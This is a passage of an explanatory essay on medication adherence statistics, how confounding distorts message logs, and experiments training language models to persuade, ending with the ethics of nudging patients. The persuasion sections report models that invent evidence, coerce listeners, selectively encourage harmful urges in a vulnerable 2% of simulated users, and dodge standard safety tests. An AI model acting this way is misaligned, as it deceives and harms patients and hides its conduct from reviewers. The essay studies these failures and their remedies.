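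*The benefits and risks of adherence to medical therapy* argues that some drugs, such as tuberculosis treatment and oral contraceptives, work only if patients adhere to them, but that for many others it is unclear whether adherence improves outcomes. The benefit can also depend on age and health. Rea, Savaré and colleagues (2023), in *Adherence to antidiabetic drug therapy and reduction of fatal events*, followed 188,983 Italians aged 65 and over who took diabetes pills. In most groups, people whose prescriptions covered more days were less likely to die. Among patients aged 85 and over in the worst health, adherence made no difference to the risk of death. More than 80% of them died during the study, and a drug that prevents complications years later has little to offer such patients.

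Two of the trials that Simpson and colleagues pooled tested drugs that turned out to increase deaths, for irregular heartbeat in one trial and for diabetes in the other. The odds of dying were 2.9 times as high for patients who took these drugs reliably as for those who didn't. The estimate is based on only 53 deaths, and its confidence interval runs from 1.04 to 8.11. Still, a texting system that learned to maximize refills of these drugs would probably have killed people while its reward increased.

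### The men who took their placebos

The Coronary Drug Project showed that adherent patients can live longer even when a drug is not the reason. Between 1966 and 1969, it enrolled 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack and gave 2,787 of them a placebo. In 1980 its researchers reported that the five-year death rate was 10.9 percentage points lower among men who took at least 80% of their placebo pills than among men who took fewer. Adjusting for many known risk factors did not remove the gap.

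A dummy pill is very unlikely to prevent that many deaths. The usual explanation, which epidemiologists call the healthy adherer effect, is that people who take their pills reliably tend to fare better for reasons other than the drug. They may smoke less, eat better or keep their appointments. Illness can also reduce adherence, since a man whose heart is failing may stop taking his pills and then die of heart failure.

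*Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018) describes two reanalyses that used methods that did not exist in 1980. The earlier one, from 2016, cut the gap from 10.9 points to 2.5 (confidence interval −2.1 to 7.0). The key step was weighting. At each visit, a statistical model estimated how likely each man was to keep taking his pills, given his medical history. A man who did something unusual for his condition, such as continuing his pills when most men that ill had stopped, got extra weight to represent the others.

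The later analysis also used the timing of each death, and it dropped men from the comparison once their adherence changed. It estimated a gap of 0.01 points, but this is not conclusive because the interval, −12.2 to 13.2, included the original gap of 10.9. Four other versions, which kept the men whose adherence changed, gave gaps between −0.7 and 4.5 points. The 2016 result is better evidence that the original gap was mostly confounding, because its interval excludes 10.9.

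Few services have data as detailed as Murray and Hernán's. They had 39 measurements from the start of the trial, including blood tests, heart tracings, smoking, exercise and how well each man had taken his pills during a two-month practice period. Staff repeated most of the measurements and checked the pill bottles every four months for five years. A refill log typically has only a name, a drug, a date and the number of tablets.

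### When measuring more doesn't help

Even very detailed records may not explain why people who reliably take their pills have better health. Hartz and He had more than 800 possible risk factors for each woman, but these explained less than 4% of the variation in who took their pills. They also didn't explain why women who took their placebos had fewer heart attacks, strokes, breast cancers and deaths. Adjusting for them made the associations stronger, because the reliable women had slightly worse risk factors to begin with. Reliable use of other medicines didn't seem to account for the gap either, since the gap was no larger among women who were also taking blood-pressure drugs, cholesterol drugs or any of 12 other common types.

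The Women's Health Initiative analysis used risk factors from the start of the study and adherence in the first year, so it couldn't account for women who fell ill during that year and stopped. Murray and Hernán could, because they had data from repeated visits. But in their later analysis, adjusting for the starting measurements alone cut the gap from 9.6 points to 1.5, so the repeated visits are probably not the whole explanation. The practice period may have helped, since it directly measured how reliable each man was.

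In the eight placebo groups that Simpson and colleagues pooled, the odds of death among good adherers were 0.56 times those among poor adherers. If 8.5% of poor adherers die, about 4.9% of good adherers would. For drugs that work, the odds ratio was 0.55. An analyst who looked only at patients on the real drugs would have attributed to the drugs a difference that was about as large with placebo.

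One way to detect this bias is to look at an outcome that the treatment shouldn't affect. Hartz and He cite a study in which people who kept taking statins had fewer road and workplace accidents, which statins shouldn't prevent. Bijlsma, Vansteelandt and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of adherence to statin therapy on cardiovascular mortality*, used this approach with 49,688 people in the Netherlands who had started statins. In a simple model that adjusted for little more than dose, age and calendar year, full adherence was associated with a 30% lower rate of death from heart disease and stroke, and with little change in deaths from lung and hormonal diseases (a ratio of 0.93). Adding more variables, mostly other drugs the patients took, made the bias worse. Statins then seemed to cut deaths from lung and hormonal diseases by an implausible 32%, and the apparent benefit for heart disease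 and stroke rose to 47%.

Adjustment also left a large gap in the Nudge trial, between patients who answered the texts and patients who stayed silent.

### How targeting distorts a message log

The sender can also create confounding by choosing whom to text. Services usually text the patients they worry about rather than a random group, and those patients do worse whatever messages they receive.

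Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients, half at high risk of lapsing and half at low risk. Without a text message, 40% of the high-risk patients and 80% of the low-risk patients would take their medicine. A text raises adherence by 5 percentage points in both groups. The clinic texts 80% of the high-risk patients and 20% of the low-risk patients.

| | High risk | Low risk | Total | Adherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
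| Got the text | 180 of 400 | 85 of 100 | 265 of 500 | 53% |
| Got no text | 40 of 100 | 320 of 400 | 360 of 500 | 72% |

The text raises adherence by 5 points, but in the raw log it seems to reduce it by 19. Comparing each group with its own past would help explain why. Before any texts, 48% of the patients who were about to get one were adherent, compared with 72% of the rest. In this example, the texted group's rise from 48% to 53% gives the correct effect. In practice, this comparison would often be wrong because clinics tend to text people who have just missed a refill. Many of them would have collected it a few days later anyway, so a useless text would appear to work.

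The standard correction uses each patient's propensity, which is the probability that the clinic would send that patient the text. Every texted patient counts as 1 divided by the propensity:

adherence if everyone got the text = (1/n) × Σ Aᵢ × Yᵢ / eᵢ

Here n is the number of patients, Aᵢ is 1 if patient i got the text and 0 otherwise, Yᵢ is 1 if the patient took the medicine, and eᵢ is the propensity. For the estimate without a text, (1 − Aᵢ) replaces Aᵢ and (1 − eᵢ) replaces eᵢ.

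Each texted high-risk patient counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25 people, and each texted low-risk patient as 1/0.2, or 5 people. The 180 and 85 adherent patients become 225 and 425, a total of 650 out of 1,000, or 65%. Among patients who weren't texted, the 40 and 320 adherent patients become 200 and 400, a total of 600, or 60%. The difference is 5 points, which is the correct effect.

The same method can estimate the results of a plan the clinic has never tried, without sending any new texts. Statisticians call this off-policy evaluation. To estimate what would happen if it texted only high-risk patients, the clinic combines the texted high-risk patients (225 after weighting) with the untexted low-risk patients (400), which gives 62.5%.

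### What a model would learn from the log

Suppose all 1,000 patients get a text. The clinic's pharmacist sends most of the high-risk patients a careful message asking about side effects, and sends most of the others a plain reminder. The careful message works 5 points better, and the numbers are the same as before. A model trained to predict refills from the wording alone would score the plain reminder at 72% and the careful message at 53%. A language model that maximized this score would send everyone the plain reminder, and adherence would be 60%, when sending everyone the careful message would give 65%. Fine-tuning on the successful messages would also favor the plain reminder, since 360 of the 625 successes followed it.

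A model trained on real logs would also learn subtler mistakes. Clinics congratulate patients who are doing well and warn those who aren't, so congratulations would look like the most effective message. The model could learn to congratulate people who stopped taking their tablets a month ago.

Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, apply the weighting idea to this kind of training. Their estimate of how well a new language model would do is

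V = (1/n) × Σ [P_new(Xᵢ) / P_log(Xᵢ)] × Yᵢ

where Xᵢ is the text that person i received and Yᵢ is the response. P_new is the probability that the new model would write that text, and P_log is the probability that the original process would have sent it. Training then adjusts the new model to raise V. If chance decided who got which text and someone recorded the odds, the estimate is correct on average.

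If the propensities are unknown, an analyst has to guess them from whatever the log contains. Suppose the log doesn't contain the patients' risk level. Half of the patients got the careful message, so the best available estimate is 50% for everyone. Every patient then gets the same weight, and the results stay at 53% and 72%. In a real clinic, the missing fact might be something a patient told the pharmacist on the phone.

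Very small propensities make the estimate unstable even when they are known. If only 1% of the low-risk patients got the careful message, that is five people, each counted as 100, and whether one of them refills moves the estimate for the whole clinic by 10 points. Analysts often cap the largest weights to prevent this, as Murray and Hernán did, but capping brings back some of the bias. With a cap of 20 here, and the total divided by the sum of the weights, the estimate for the careful message would average about 52% instead of 65%. If the propensity is zero, the log has no information about how those patients would respond to the message.

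Lin and colleagues also describe a doubly robust version, which adds a second model that predicts the response to each text. Weighting then corrects only the prediction errors, which usually makes the estimate steadier. The estimate is right on average if either the propensities or the predictions are correct. With random assignment the propensities are known, so the prediction model can safely be trained on a much larger log of old, ordinary messages. Without random assignment this protection is weaker, because a fact missing from the log, such as the patient's fainting, is likely to make both the propensities and the predictions wrong.

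Free text makes this harder. With two standard messages, each has hundreds of recipients, but when a pharmacist or a language model writes every message afresh, almost no text appears twice. Nobody knows the probability that a pharmacist would have written a given message. A language model's probabilities can be computed, but they multiply along the length of the message. If the new model gives each of 40 words a 10% higher probability than the old one did, the message gets a weight of 1.1⁴⁰, or about 45. If each word's probability is 10% lower, the weight is about 0.015, so a few messages with high weights can dominate the estimate.

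Lin and colleagues think a lack of overlap between the old and new texts is unlikely to be a problem, since developers often first fine-tune the model on similar text. Fine-tuning makes zero probabilities rarer, but the weights can still vary enormously. A message may also mention facts about its reader, such as a recent fall, so a service would never send it to anyone else.

Randomizing a broad feature of the message, such as whether it asks about side effects, is more workable than randomizing its exact wording. The random-message group in the DIAMANTE trial produced a log of this kind, in which the probability of sending each type of message was known.

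### A 90% that is easy to misread

For REINFORCE, Lauffenburger and colleagues report average adherence on days when a text contained each ingredient and on the day after, but such raw averages are easy to over-interpret.

| Ingredient in the text | Adherence that day | Adherence the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on recent pill-taking | 90.7% | 90.2% |
| Negative framing | 81.1% | 81.9% |
| Reminder or information | 76.3% | 76.0% |
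| Question to reflect on | 76.2% | 76.1% |
| Positive framing | 76.1% | 75.8% |
| Mention of loved ones | 76.1% | 75.7% |

Adherence was about 14 points higher with feedback, but this difference doesn't show that feedback raises adherence by that much or that every patient should get it. It compares raw averages, and the algorithm did not choose at random. Its choices depended partly on whether the patient had already taken that day's dose. If it tended to send feedback to patients who had, some of the difference would reflect doses taken before the message was sent.

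Feedback could have no effect and still produce the same number if it went mostly to reliable patients. For example, if nine in ten feedback texts went to patients who take 95% of their doses and the rest went to patients who take 52%, the average would be 90.7%. Adherence varied so much between patients in this trial that such a split is plausible. The next-day figures are almost the same as the same-day ones, which is consistent with this explanation but also with the texts having a lasting effect.

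Nearly half of the texts combined at least four ingredients, so the four figures near 76% come from largely the same messages and don't show that those ingredients work equally well.

Lauffenburger and colleagues also used a clustering program to group the 29 patients by their average adherence after each type of text. Nine seemed to do best with feedback, four with feedback or a mention of loved ones, and 16 equally well with every type. Clustering returns groups whether or not real ones exist, and here it used the same unweighted averages. The researchers call the analysis exploratory. To use the data for training, someone would need to know how likely the algorithm was to choose each text it sent, and to compare texts among patients in the same situation.

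### People who disappear from the data

Adherence statistics can leave out people who never start a medication or who stop soon after starting. Tang and colleagues began with 3,000 people with newly diagnosed high blood pressure. They excluded 652 who never filled a prescription for it, some of whom may never have had one, and 98 more who didn't refill within a year. Medicare's measures similarly require at least two fills, so both leave out someone who takes one bottle home, feels awful and never goes back. A model trained on these statistics would learn nothing about the patients who had the most trouble getting started.

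Others leave later, sometimes because of a message. In a hypothetical trial, 100 patients get a frightening text and another 100 get a gentle one. All 100 who get the gentle text keep the app that reports their doses, and 65 of them take their medicine. The frightening text leads 20 patients to delete the app, and only 5 of those 20 take their medicine. Of the 80 who keep the app, 56 take their medicine. The log therefore shows 70% adherence for the frightening text and 65% for the gentle one, but the rate for the frightening text is only 61% when all 100 patients are counted.

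Researchers can also adjust for dropout by giving more weight to people who stayed but resembled those who left. Murray and Hernán did this for missed visits. When a man missed one or two visits in a row, they carried his last adherence reading forward, and after a third they stopped counting him. Weighting works only if the records show why people leave, and someone who blocks a number rarely explains why. The direction of the bias is also hard to guess, because people who leave a program don't always stop treatment, as the patients who texted STOP in the Nudge trial showed.

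In REINFORCE, three patients in the texting group and one in the control group went 30 days or more without using their bottles. Excluding their data from that point on did not change the result, but in a trial of 60, a few more such patients could have changed it. Although pharmacy records have other faults, they continue after a patient mutes the texts, so a service can count refills for everyone it messaged, including people who asked it to stop.

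## Experiments that train models to persuade

Prescription refills are too slow and noisy a signal for training a language model, so researchers who train models to persuade usually reward a faster one, such as what a reader believes right after seeing the message. That reader is often another language model. This training has made models more persuasive, and in most of the experiments it has also made them less truthful. Nearly all of the evidence comes from politics, sales and simulated conversations, so applying it to patients takes some judgment.

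### What a persuasion reward leaves out

In training on a persuasion reward, the model writes several messages for the same person, and a person or a program scores each one by how far it moved that person's belief, intention or behavior. Messages that score above the group's average become more likely. Over many rounds, this raises the expected reward:

J = E[R(x, m)]

Here x is a patient, m is a message the model writes for her, R is the reward, and E is the average over all patients and all messages the model might write. If the service rewards intention, R is the patient's stated intention after the message minus her stated intention before it.

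This formula ignores whether the message is true, what it omits, and whether the patient is better off following it, except where these happen to change R. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which openly uses reasons and evidence. A persuasion reward is the same for both. Jones and Bergen also warn that reinforcement learning could find shortcuts to persuasion that its developers never thought of.

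Suppose a blood-pressure drug lowers a patient's risk of a stroke over the next five years from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100. Of 100 people like her who take it, one avoids a stroke because of the drug, one has a stroke anyway, and 98 would not have had one either way. "Halves your risk" is also true, but it would be just as true of a fall from 40 in 100 to 20 in 100. Now suppose stating the absolute figures raises patients' intention to take the drug by 5 points, "halves your risk" raises it by 10, and the false claim "prevents most strokes" raises it by 15. These gains are invented, as is the speed of learning in the table, where each round of training doubles a message's odds relative to another for every 5-point advantage in intention.

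| Message | Gain in intention | Share of messages at the start | After 3 rounds | After 6 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers your risk from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100 | 5 | 90% | 40% | 2% |
| Halves your risk | 10 | 9% | 32% | 12% |
| Prevents most strokes | 15 | 1% | 28% | 86% |

The relative figure becomes more common first, and then the false claim overtakes it. Meanwhile, the average gain in intention rises from 5.6 points to 14.2, so people running a service that tracked only intention would think the training was going well.

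A fact-check would remove the third message, and the second would then win. To tell the first two apart, the service has to ask what the patient now believes, for example how many people in 100 the drug saves from a stroke. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similar measure of deception, which records how much further the listener's beliefs are from the facts after a conversation than before it. Across 60 dialogues, this measure had a correlation of 0.79 with people's ratings of deception, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements.

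### Prosecutors trained on simulated jurors

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small language models to act as prosecutors to test the effects of a persuasion reward. They used 1,221 trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each trial comes with a fixed list of evidence, so a checker can tell when the prosecutor makes something up, whereas in an open debate an invented fact is hard to distinguish from an obscure one.

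The prosecutor argued for three rounds, and after each round a larger model playing the juror reported the probability that the defendant was guilty. The reward was the total rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting, and it did not depend on whether the defendant was actually guilty. The prosecutor's instructions included "Be honest about what you present," while the juror's instructions said that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true.

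Some jurors started neutral, at 50%, and "stubborn" ones started at 10%. Before training, the two main models moved the stubborn jurors by an average of 49 and 37 percentage points. After 100 training steps, both moved them by 86, close to the maximum of 90. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

In a case about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, the trained prosecutor cited surveillance video from a public house. Another model checked the transcripts for 42 persuasion strategies, 11 of which Wei and colleagues classed as misaligned. Four of the 11 distort the facts and seven are coercive. The stolen-bag case contains these four, shown here with hypothetical refill texts that would do the same thing:

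| Strategy | What the prosecutor did | A refill text of that kind |
|---|---|---|
| False information | Cited a video that doesn't exist | "Your tests show early kidney damage," when nobody tested her |
| Misrepresentation | Claimed only one defendant could enter a room, though its key was on the outside | "Your doctor says you can't stop," when the doctor offered to discuss it |
| Belief coercion | Told the juror that the probability of guilt was now over 90% | "You now accept that you need these tablets" |
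| Procedural manipulation | Treated a written confession as sufficient for conviction | "You need permission to stop treatment" |

The first three grew the most in training. After training against a neutral juror, the prosecutor invented evidence in 73% of trials, but against a stubborn juror it did so in nearly all of them. This is worrying for health messages because some patients who resist a refill text have good reasons, such as the woman who faints on her tablets.

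The behavior also spread to tasks the models had not trained on. In one, which Abdulhai and colleagues designed, a nutritionist tries to persuade a patient to adopt habits that give them more energy. The task uses a list of five facts, for example that exercise helps and herbal tea doesn't. After courtroom training, the larger of the two main models invented more than twice as many claims in this task as before. This is the study's only health result, and it is weak because the task has just 28 versions and the checker, which looks for specific claims missing from the list, may have counted some true statements about nutrition as inventions.

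### Why the prosecutors made things up

Wei and colleagues analyzed 8,800 transcripts to look for what convinced the juror, adjusting for the strength of each case, the model and the prompt. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information were among the strategies most strongly associated with convincing the juror. Logical argument and anchoring (giving the listener an early reference point to judge from) were also associated with convincing the juror. The models could therefore have earned reward honestly, but the reward did not favor honest methods. These associations don't prove that any one strategy changed the juror's mind.

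The second cause is that training made the models worse at recognizing claims they had invented. The researchers collected invented claims from the start, middle and end of training and asked the models whether each was a fact of the case. Claims from late in training were easier to spot, presumably because they were more blatant. But given the same claims, models made more mistakes later in training than earlier. They also made more mistakes when asked mid-trial, while they were playing the prosecutor, than when asked separately. A health service that trained a model to persuade and then had it check its own messages would be relying on an ability that the training had weakened.

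### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy was to list the permitted and forbidden strategies in the prompt. Before any training, this reduced the number of forbidden strategies per trial by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger. Fine-tuning on transcripts that used no forbidden strategies reduced the number by 16% to 45%. Both reductions mostly disappeared once training on the persuasion reward began. Sometimes the model identified the forbidden strategies in its written reasoning and then used them in its argument.

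Another attempted remedy was training the models to recognize invented evidence. They became nearly perfect at this but still used about as many forbidden strategies as before.

Changing the reward worked. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each forbidden strategy the prosecutor used. Moving the stubborn juror from 10% to 100% certainty earns 0.9, so three forbidden strategies cancel the largest possible gain. The table shows changes relative to the starting model, with the smaller model first in each pair.

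| Training | Forbidden strategies per trial | How far the juror moved |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion reward only | Over 25% more | 76% and 132% further |
| With the penalty | 57% and 55% fewer | 27% and 26% further |
| With the penalty, after fine-tuning on clean transcripts from a stronger model | 72% and 61% fewer | 31% and 49% further |

The penalized models still became more persuasive, but their gain was well under half that of models trained without the penalty. The penalty also reduced coercion more than distortion. The reverse would be better for health messages, where a false statement about a drug is probably more dangerous than a pushy sentence.

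A bigger problem for health is that the 31 strategies the penalty permits include framing, appeals to guilt and fear, time pressure, and creating a sense of shortage. A model trained with this penalty to promote the stroke drug could switch from "prevents most strokes" to "halves your risk", which is framing and therefore permitted.

The figures also depend on one model, which played the juror, checked the transcripts and supplied the penalties. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts on 30 transcripts, but they saw the verdicts first, which tends to raise agreement.

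Abdulhai and colleagues penalized false beliefs directly, in a task where a seller persuades a buyer to view a house. The deception score was 0.49 for a standard model and 0.11 for the model trained with the penalty. The seller's task score fell from 0.53 to 0.40, a drop of about a quarter that they describe as no significant sacrifice. Honesty may not have caused the drop, because a model trained for the task score alone also got 0.40. Fine-tuning on filtered conversations lowered the deception score to 0.25 and gave a task score of 0.52.

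### Training for approval

A health app could train its model to earn thumbs-up ratings from users rather than to change their beliefs. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about an urge to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and some approved of replies that encouraged it. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging users to act on these urges.

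The researchers then made only 2% of the users respond this way. The chatbot learned to encourage the 2% and give sensible advice to everyone else. In the main version, it could identify the 2% from background notes suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on it, but it also learned to target them when the notes didn't describe them as gullible.

The expected-reward formula explains why so small a group is enough. J is an average, so it can be split by type of user:

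J = 0.98 × (average reward from most users) + 0.02 × (average reward from vulnerable users)

If the model can distinguish the two groups, it can raise the second term without lowering the first. The small share slows learning but doesn't change which replies earn the most from that group.

This kind of targeting is hard to catch. A reviewer who read 50 conversations at random would have a 36% chance of seeing none from the vulnerable 2% of users. The targeted chatbot also scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

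Williams and colleagues tried two main safeguards. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful replies, even when it made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having a second model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In another, where the chatbot booked travel and the booking tool failed, this filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that the booking had gone through, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of their trips instead.

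A chatbot rewarded for refills might pressure the woman who faints to keep taking her tablets, while one rewarded for approval might tell a patient who wants to stop that skipping tablets is fine. The experiment used simulated users, and the researchers decided what feedback the vulnerable ones would give. They argue that the result matters as long as a few real people would reward bad advice, which seems a safe assumption.

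### Persuasion and accuracy with real people

Hackenburg and colleagues tested political persuasion on real people and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. When a second model picked the most persuasive reply for openly available models, the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations raised that share by 4.9 percentage points but hardly made the models more persuasive.

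Prompting reduced accuracy more than either kind of training did. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation and get 30% of them wrong, compared with an average of 16% across all conditions.

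When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Persuasion rose with the number of claims, whether or not they were true, so the false claims look like a side effect of making so many claims in one conversation. If the same is true in health, a service could remove the false claims without making its messages much less persuasive.

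In the courtroom experiment, by contrast, invented evidence was associated with a more convinced juror. One reason may be that the juror was instructed to trust the evidence. The training was also much stronger. Reinforcement learning has no fixed limit on how much more common it can make a type of reply, whereas picking the best of 12 replies can make it at most 12 times as common at that point in the conversation, so an invention that used to appear once in 1,000 replies would still be rare.

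El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between pairs of messages, and each model was trained on the winning messages. In the version shown here, each model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Another model checked the sales pitches for misrepresentation and the campaign statements and social media posts for disinformation.

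| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained version | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six rows, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. They became less common in the last row, so persuasion training doesn't always reduce honesty. The abstract describes the increase in the fifth row as 188.6% more disinformation, a relative figure that amounts to about three more misleading posts in every 100. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from two different training methods.

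El and Zou showed some of the sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The simulated buyers preferred it at nearly the same rate, 55.9%.

### How far this applies to patients

Given these results, a model trained to persuade simulated patients would probably also be somewhat more persuasive to real ones. It is less clear that real patients would change their behavior. El and Zou's participants said which product they would be more likely to buy, but didn't have to buy it. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions, and only 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later. In the American HPV trial described earlier, chatbots raised parents' intentions without increasing reported vaccinations.

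The side effects may carry over to health messages more easily than the benefits. A patient has good reason to believe a text from her own clinic, so she is more like the trusting juror than like a voter arguing with an unfamiliar chatbot. Patients may also be ill or worried, and a model that has learned to look for easily influenced people could find many among them.

The danger that a model will learn to distort the facts probably depends on how strong the honest case is. For a vaccine with a large benefit and few harms, a model can get most of its reward with accurate statements. For a drug that helps 1 person in 100 and makes some of the others dizzy, accurate statements will leave many sensible people unpersuaded, so distortion can increase the reward more. This is a prediction based on how the reward works, and none of these experiments tested it.

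Tailoring seems to matter less than many people fear. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, giving the models personal information about the listener made them only 0.4 points more persuasive on average. But that average may hide larger effects on some people, as it did for the vulnerable 2% in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

### Language models as stand-ins for patients

Training takes a huge number of responses, so developers would like to get them from simulated patients. Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?*, using data from four earlier studies with real users, three on quitting smoking and one on mental well-being. They described a user to a language model, for example someone who feels confident about preparing to quit, sees little point in it and doesn't want feedback, but gets a message from a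 human coach. The model then predicted how much effort the person would put into the next activity and how their attitudes would change. The researchers trained a reinforcement learning system on these predictions and tested its choices in a simulation built from the real data.

Systems trained on the predictions did better than random choices and the worst possible choices. Only one of the five language models, Llama 3.3 70B, came close to the best possible choices, and only in the study about human feedback. The best language models were about as accurate as people who made the same predictions, which suggests that much of the problem is the difference between imagined and actual behavior.

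Between 40 and 200 real responses per option gave better estimates than any language model or the human raters. For a service choosing among five kinds of message, that means a pilot with 200 to 1,000 responses. Generating more than about 200 simulated responses per option barely helped, so the remaining errors were mostly systematic. This is a serious problem for training, because a model rewarded by a simulated patient will learn whatever influences that simulation, even where it differs from real patients. The language models in this test date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But the simulated participants in the 2026 vaccination study described earlier also failed to reproduce the effects of the interventions.

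Simulation may be more useful for learning how a system should use what patients tell it. *Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States* (Karine and Marlin, 2025) presents a method in which a language model uses people's own descriptions of their current situation to adjust the choices of a reinforcement learning system that encourages physical activity. The method improved the system's choices, but only in a simulation where another language model wrote the descriptions.

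### Rewards for good care

Developers have also trained medical models on simulated patients without rewarding persuasion. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on 57,000 simulated cases, some with patients who withheld information or resisted advice. The reward combined scores for diagnosis, treatment plan, communication, record-keeping and other skills with penalties for safety failures. In difficult simulated cases, the share of good diagnoses rose from 81% to 88%. Clinicians who compared the trained and untrained versions on 97 cases preferred the trained one 87.6% of the time.

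In a follow-up, *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to first psychiatric interviews. Thirty-two psychiatrists played patients, and 15 others scored the transcripts without knowing which version of the model had produced them. The trained model did better in 46 of 60 matched pairs. In simulated cases designed to provoke mistakes, it underestimated the urgency of acute safety risks 12.9% of the time, compared with 30.5% before training.

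Both medical models and the dishonest prosecutors were trained with the same algorithm, group relative policy optimization. The difference in safety most likely comes from the reward, which included safety in the medical experiments but not in the courtroom.

Even a score designed to measure good care is only a proxy for it. In the psychiatric study, the automatic score nearly doubled on simulated cases, while psychiatrists' average rating of clinical skill rose only from 2.3 to 3.0 out of 5. The trained model recommended thorough and appropriate treatment in 46.7% of the interviews with psychiatrists. It took a median of 60 turns per interview, compared with 8 for the untrained version. The psychiatrists had agreed to play patients, and many real patients would give up before answering 60 messages.

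Neither medical model learned from real patients' outcomes. Liévin and colleagues cite older reinforcement learning systems that learned treatment choices from hospital records, such as how much fluid to give patients in intensive care, but those systems don't write messages. Among the messaging systems described so far, the bandit in REINFORCE had one of the rewards closest to a health outcome. It couldn't make up claims because it only chose among texts that people had written, but a language model that earned the same reward for texts it wrote itself would be able to.

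## Ethical arguments about nudging patients

Even if a health service sends patients only true messages, it must decide whether it is ethical to choose among them by how many people they influence. Philosophers have debated a version of this question since 2008, when the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein published *Nudge*. Much of the debate concerned examples like cafeteria lines and pension forms, but it also applies to messages that language models write.

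### The case for nudging

Thaler and Sunstein argue that the setting in which people choose always affects what they choose. A leaflet, for example, has to list either the benefits or the harms first, and either order may sway someone. They add that a nudge takes no option away. In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, Sunstein (2015) makes both points in reply to critics who thought nudging threatened human agency. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, he compares nudges to GPS devices, which help people get where they already want to go.

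The claim that some influence is unavoidable is strong for a leaflet, which has to put something first, but weaker for a text message, which the clinic could choose not to send. The claim also doesn't settle which wording or order to use. A clinic writing a leaflet could pick the order that gives patients the most accurate idea of the drug, rather than the one that produces the most refills.

It is also easier than it seems for a clinic to keep patients' options open. A patient who faints on her blood-pressure tablets can ignore every refill text, but the Nudge trial's "reply 1 or 2" message had no reply for someone who had decided to stop. Adding a third choice, such as "reply 3 if you'd rather not take this drug", would take almost no effort, and the clinic needs to know when a patient doesn't want a drug.

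As a safeguard, Thaler and Sunstein require that a nudge make people better off, as judged by themselves. In a later essay, Sunstein asks whether this means their judgment before the nudge or after it. Suppose a frightening text persuades a man to take a drug he had decided against. If his earlier judgment counts, the text fails the test, but so would a text that changed his mind by teaching him something important. If his later judgment counts, any sufficiently persuasive message passes, because the message itself produces his approval.

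Thaler and Sunstein judge nudges by the preferences a person would have without errors of reasoning. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that such preferences may not exist, because behavioral economists have found that people lack a stable ranking of their options. The objection matters little for someone who wants a flu shot and forgets, but it is serious for someone weighing a drug that slightly lowers the risk of a stroke and makes some people dizzy, since her preference may form only as she thinks the choice through.

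### Replacing the patient's judgment

In a 2010 essay quoted in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018), the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch distinguished freedom from autonomy. People are free if the alternatives remain available, and autonomous to the extent that they control their own evaluations and deliberation. A nudge that exploits inattention or fear of loss barely reduces people's freedom, but it substitutes the nudger's judgment for their own.

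Hausman and Welch imagine a government that gets people to brush their teeth more often by flashing a subliminal message during television programs. Although nobody would lose an option, they think this might threaten liberty more than punishing drivers who don't wear seat belts, because a driver who buckles up still makes a decision. Gingerich (2015) quotes a related complaint from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who sees "an element of insult" in Sunstein's approach.

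Hausman and Welch concede that shaping a choice must be permissible when nobody can avoid shaping it. They also accept cooling-off periods and rules that require people to make an active choice, since these counteract errors without pushing toward either option, and nudges that leave a person's reasoning no more distorted than it would have been anyway. A refill reminder is easy to defend, because a patient who forgets has made no judgment for the clinic to replace. "Skipping your tablets raises your risk of a stroke" is a harder case. It gives a true reason, but a service that prefers it to the gain-framed version only because losses frighten people more is exploiting the kind of weakness that concerns Hausman and Welch.

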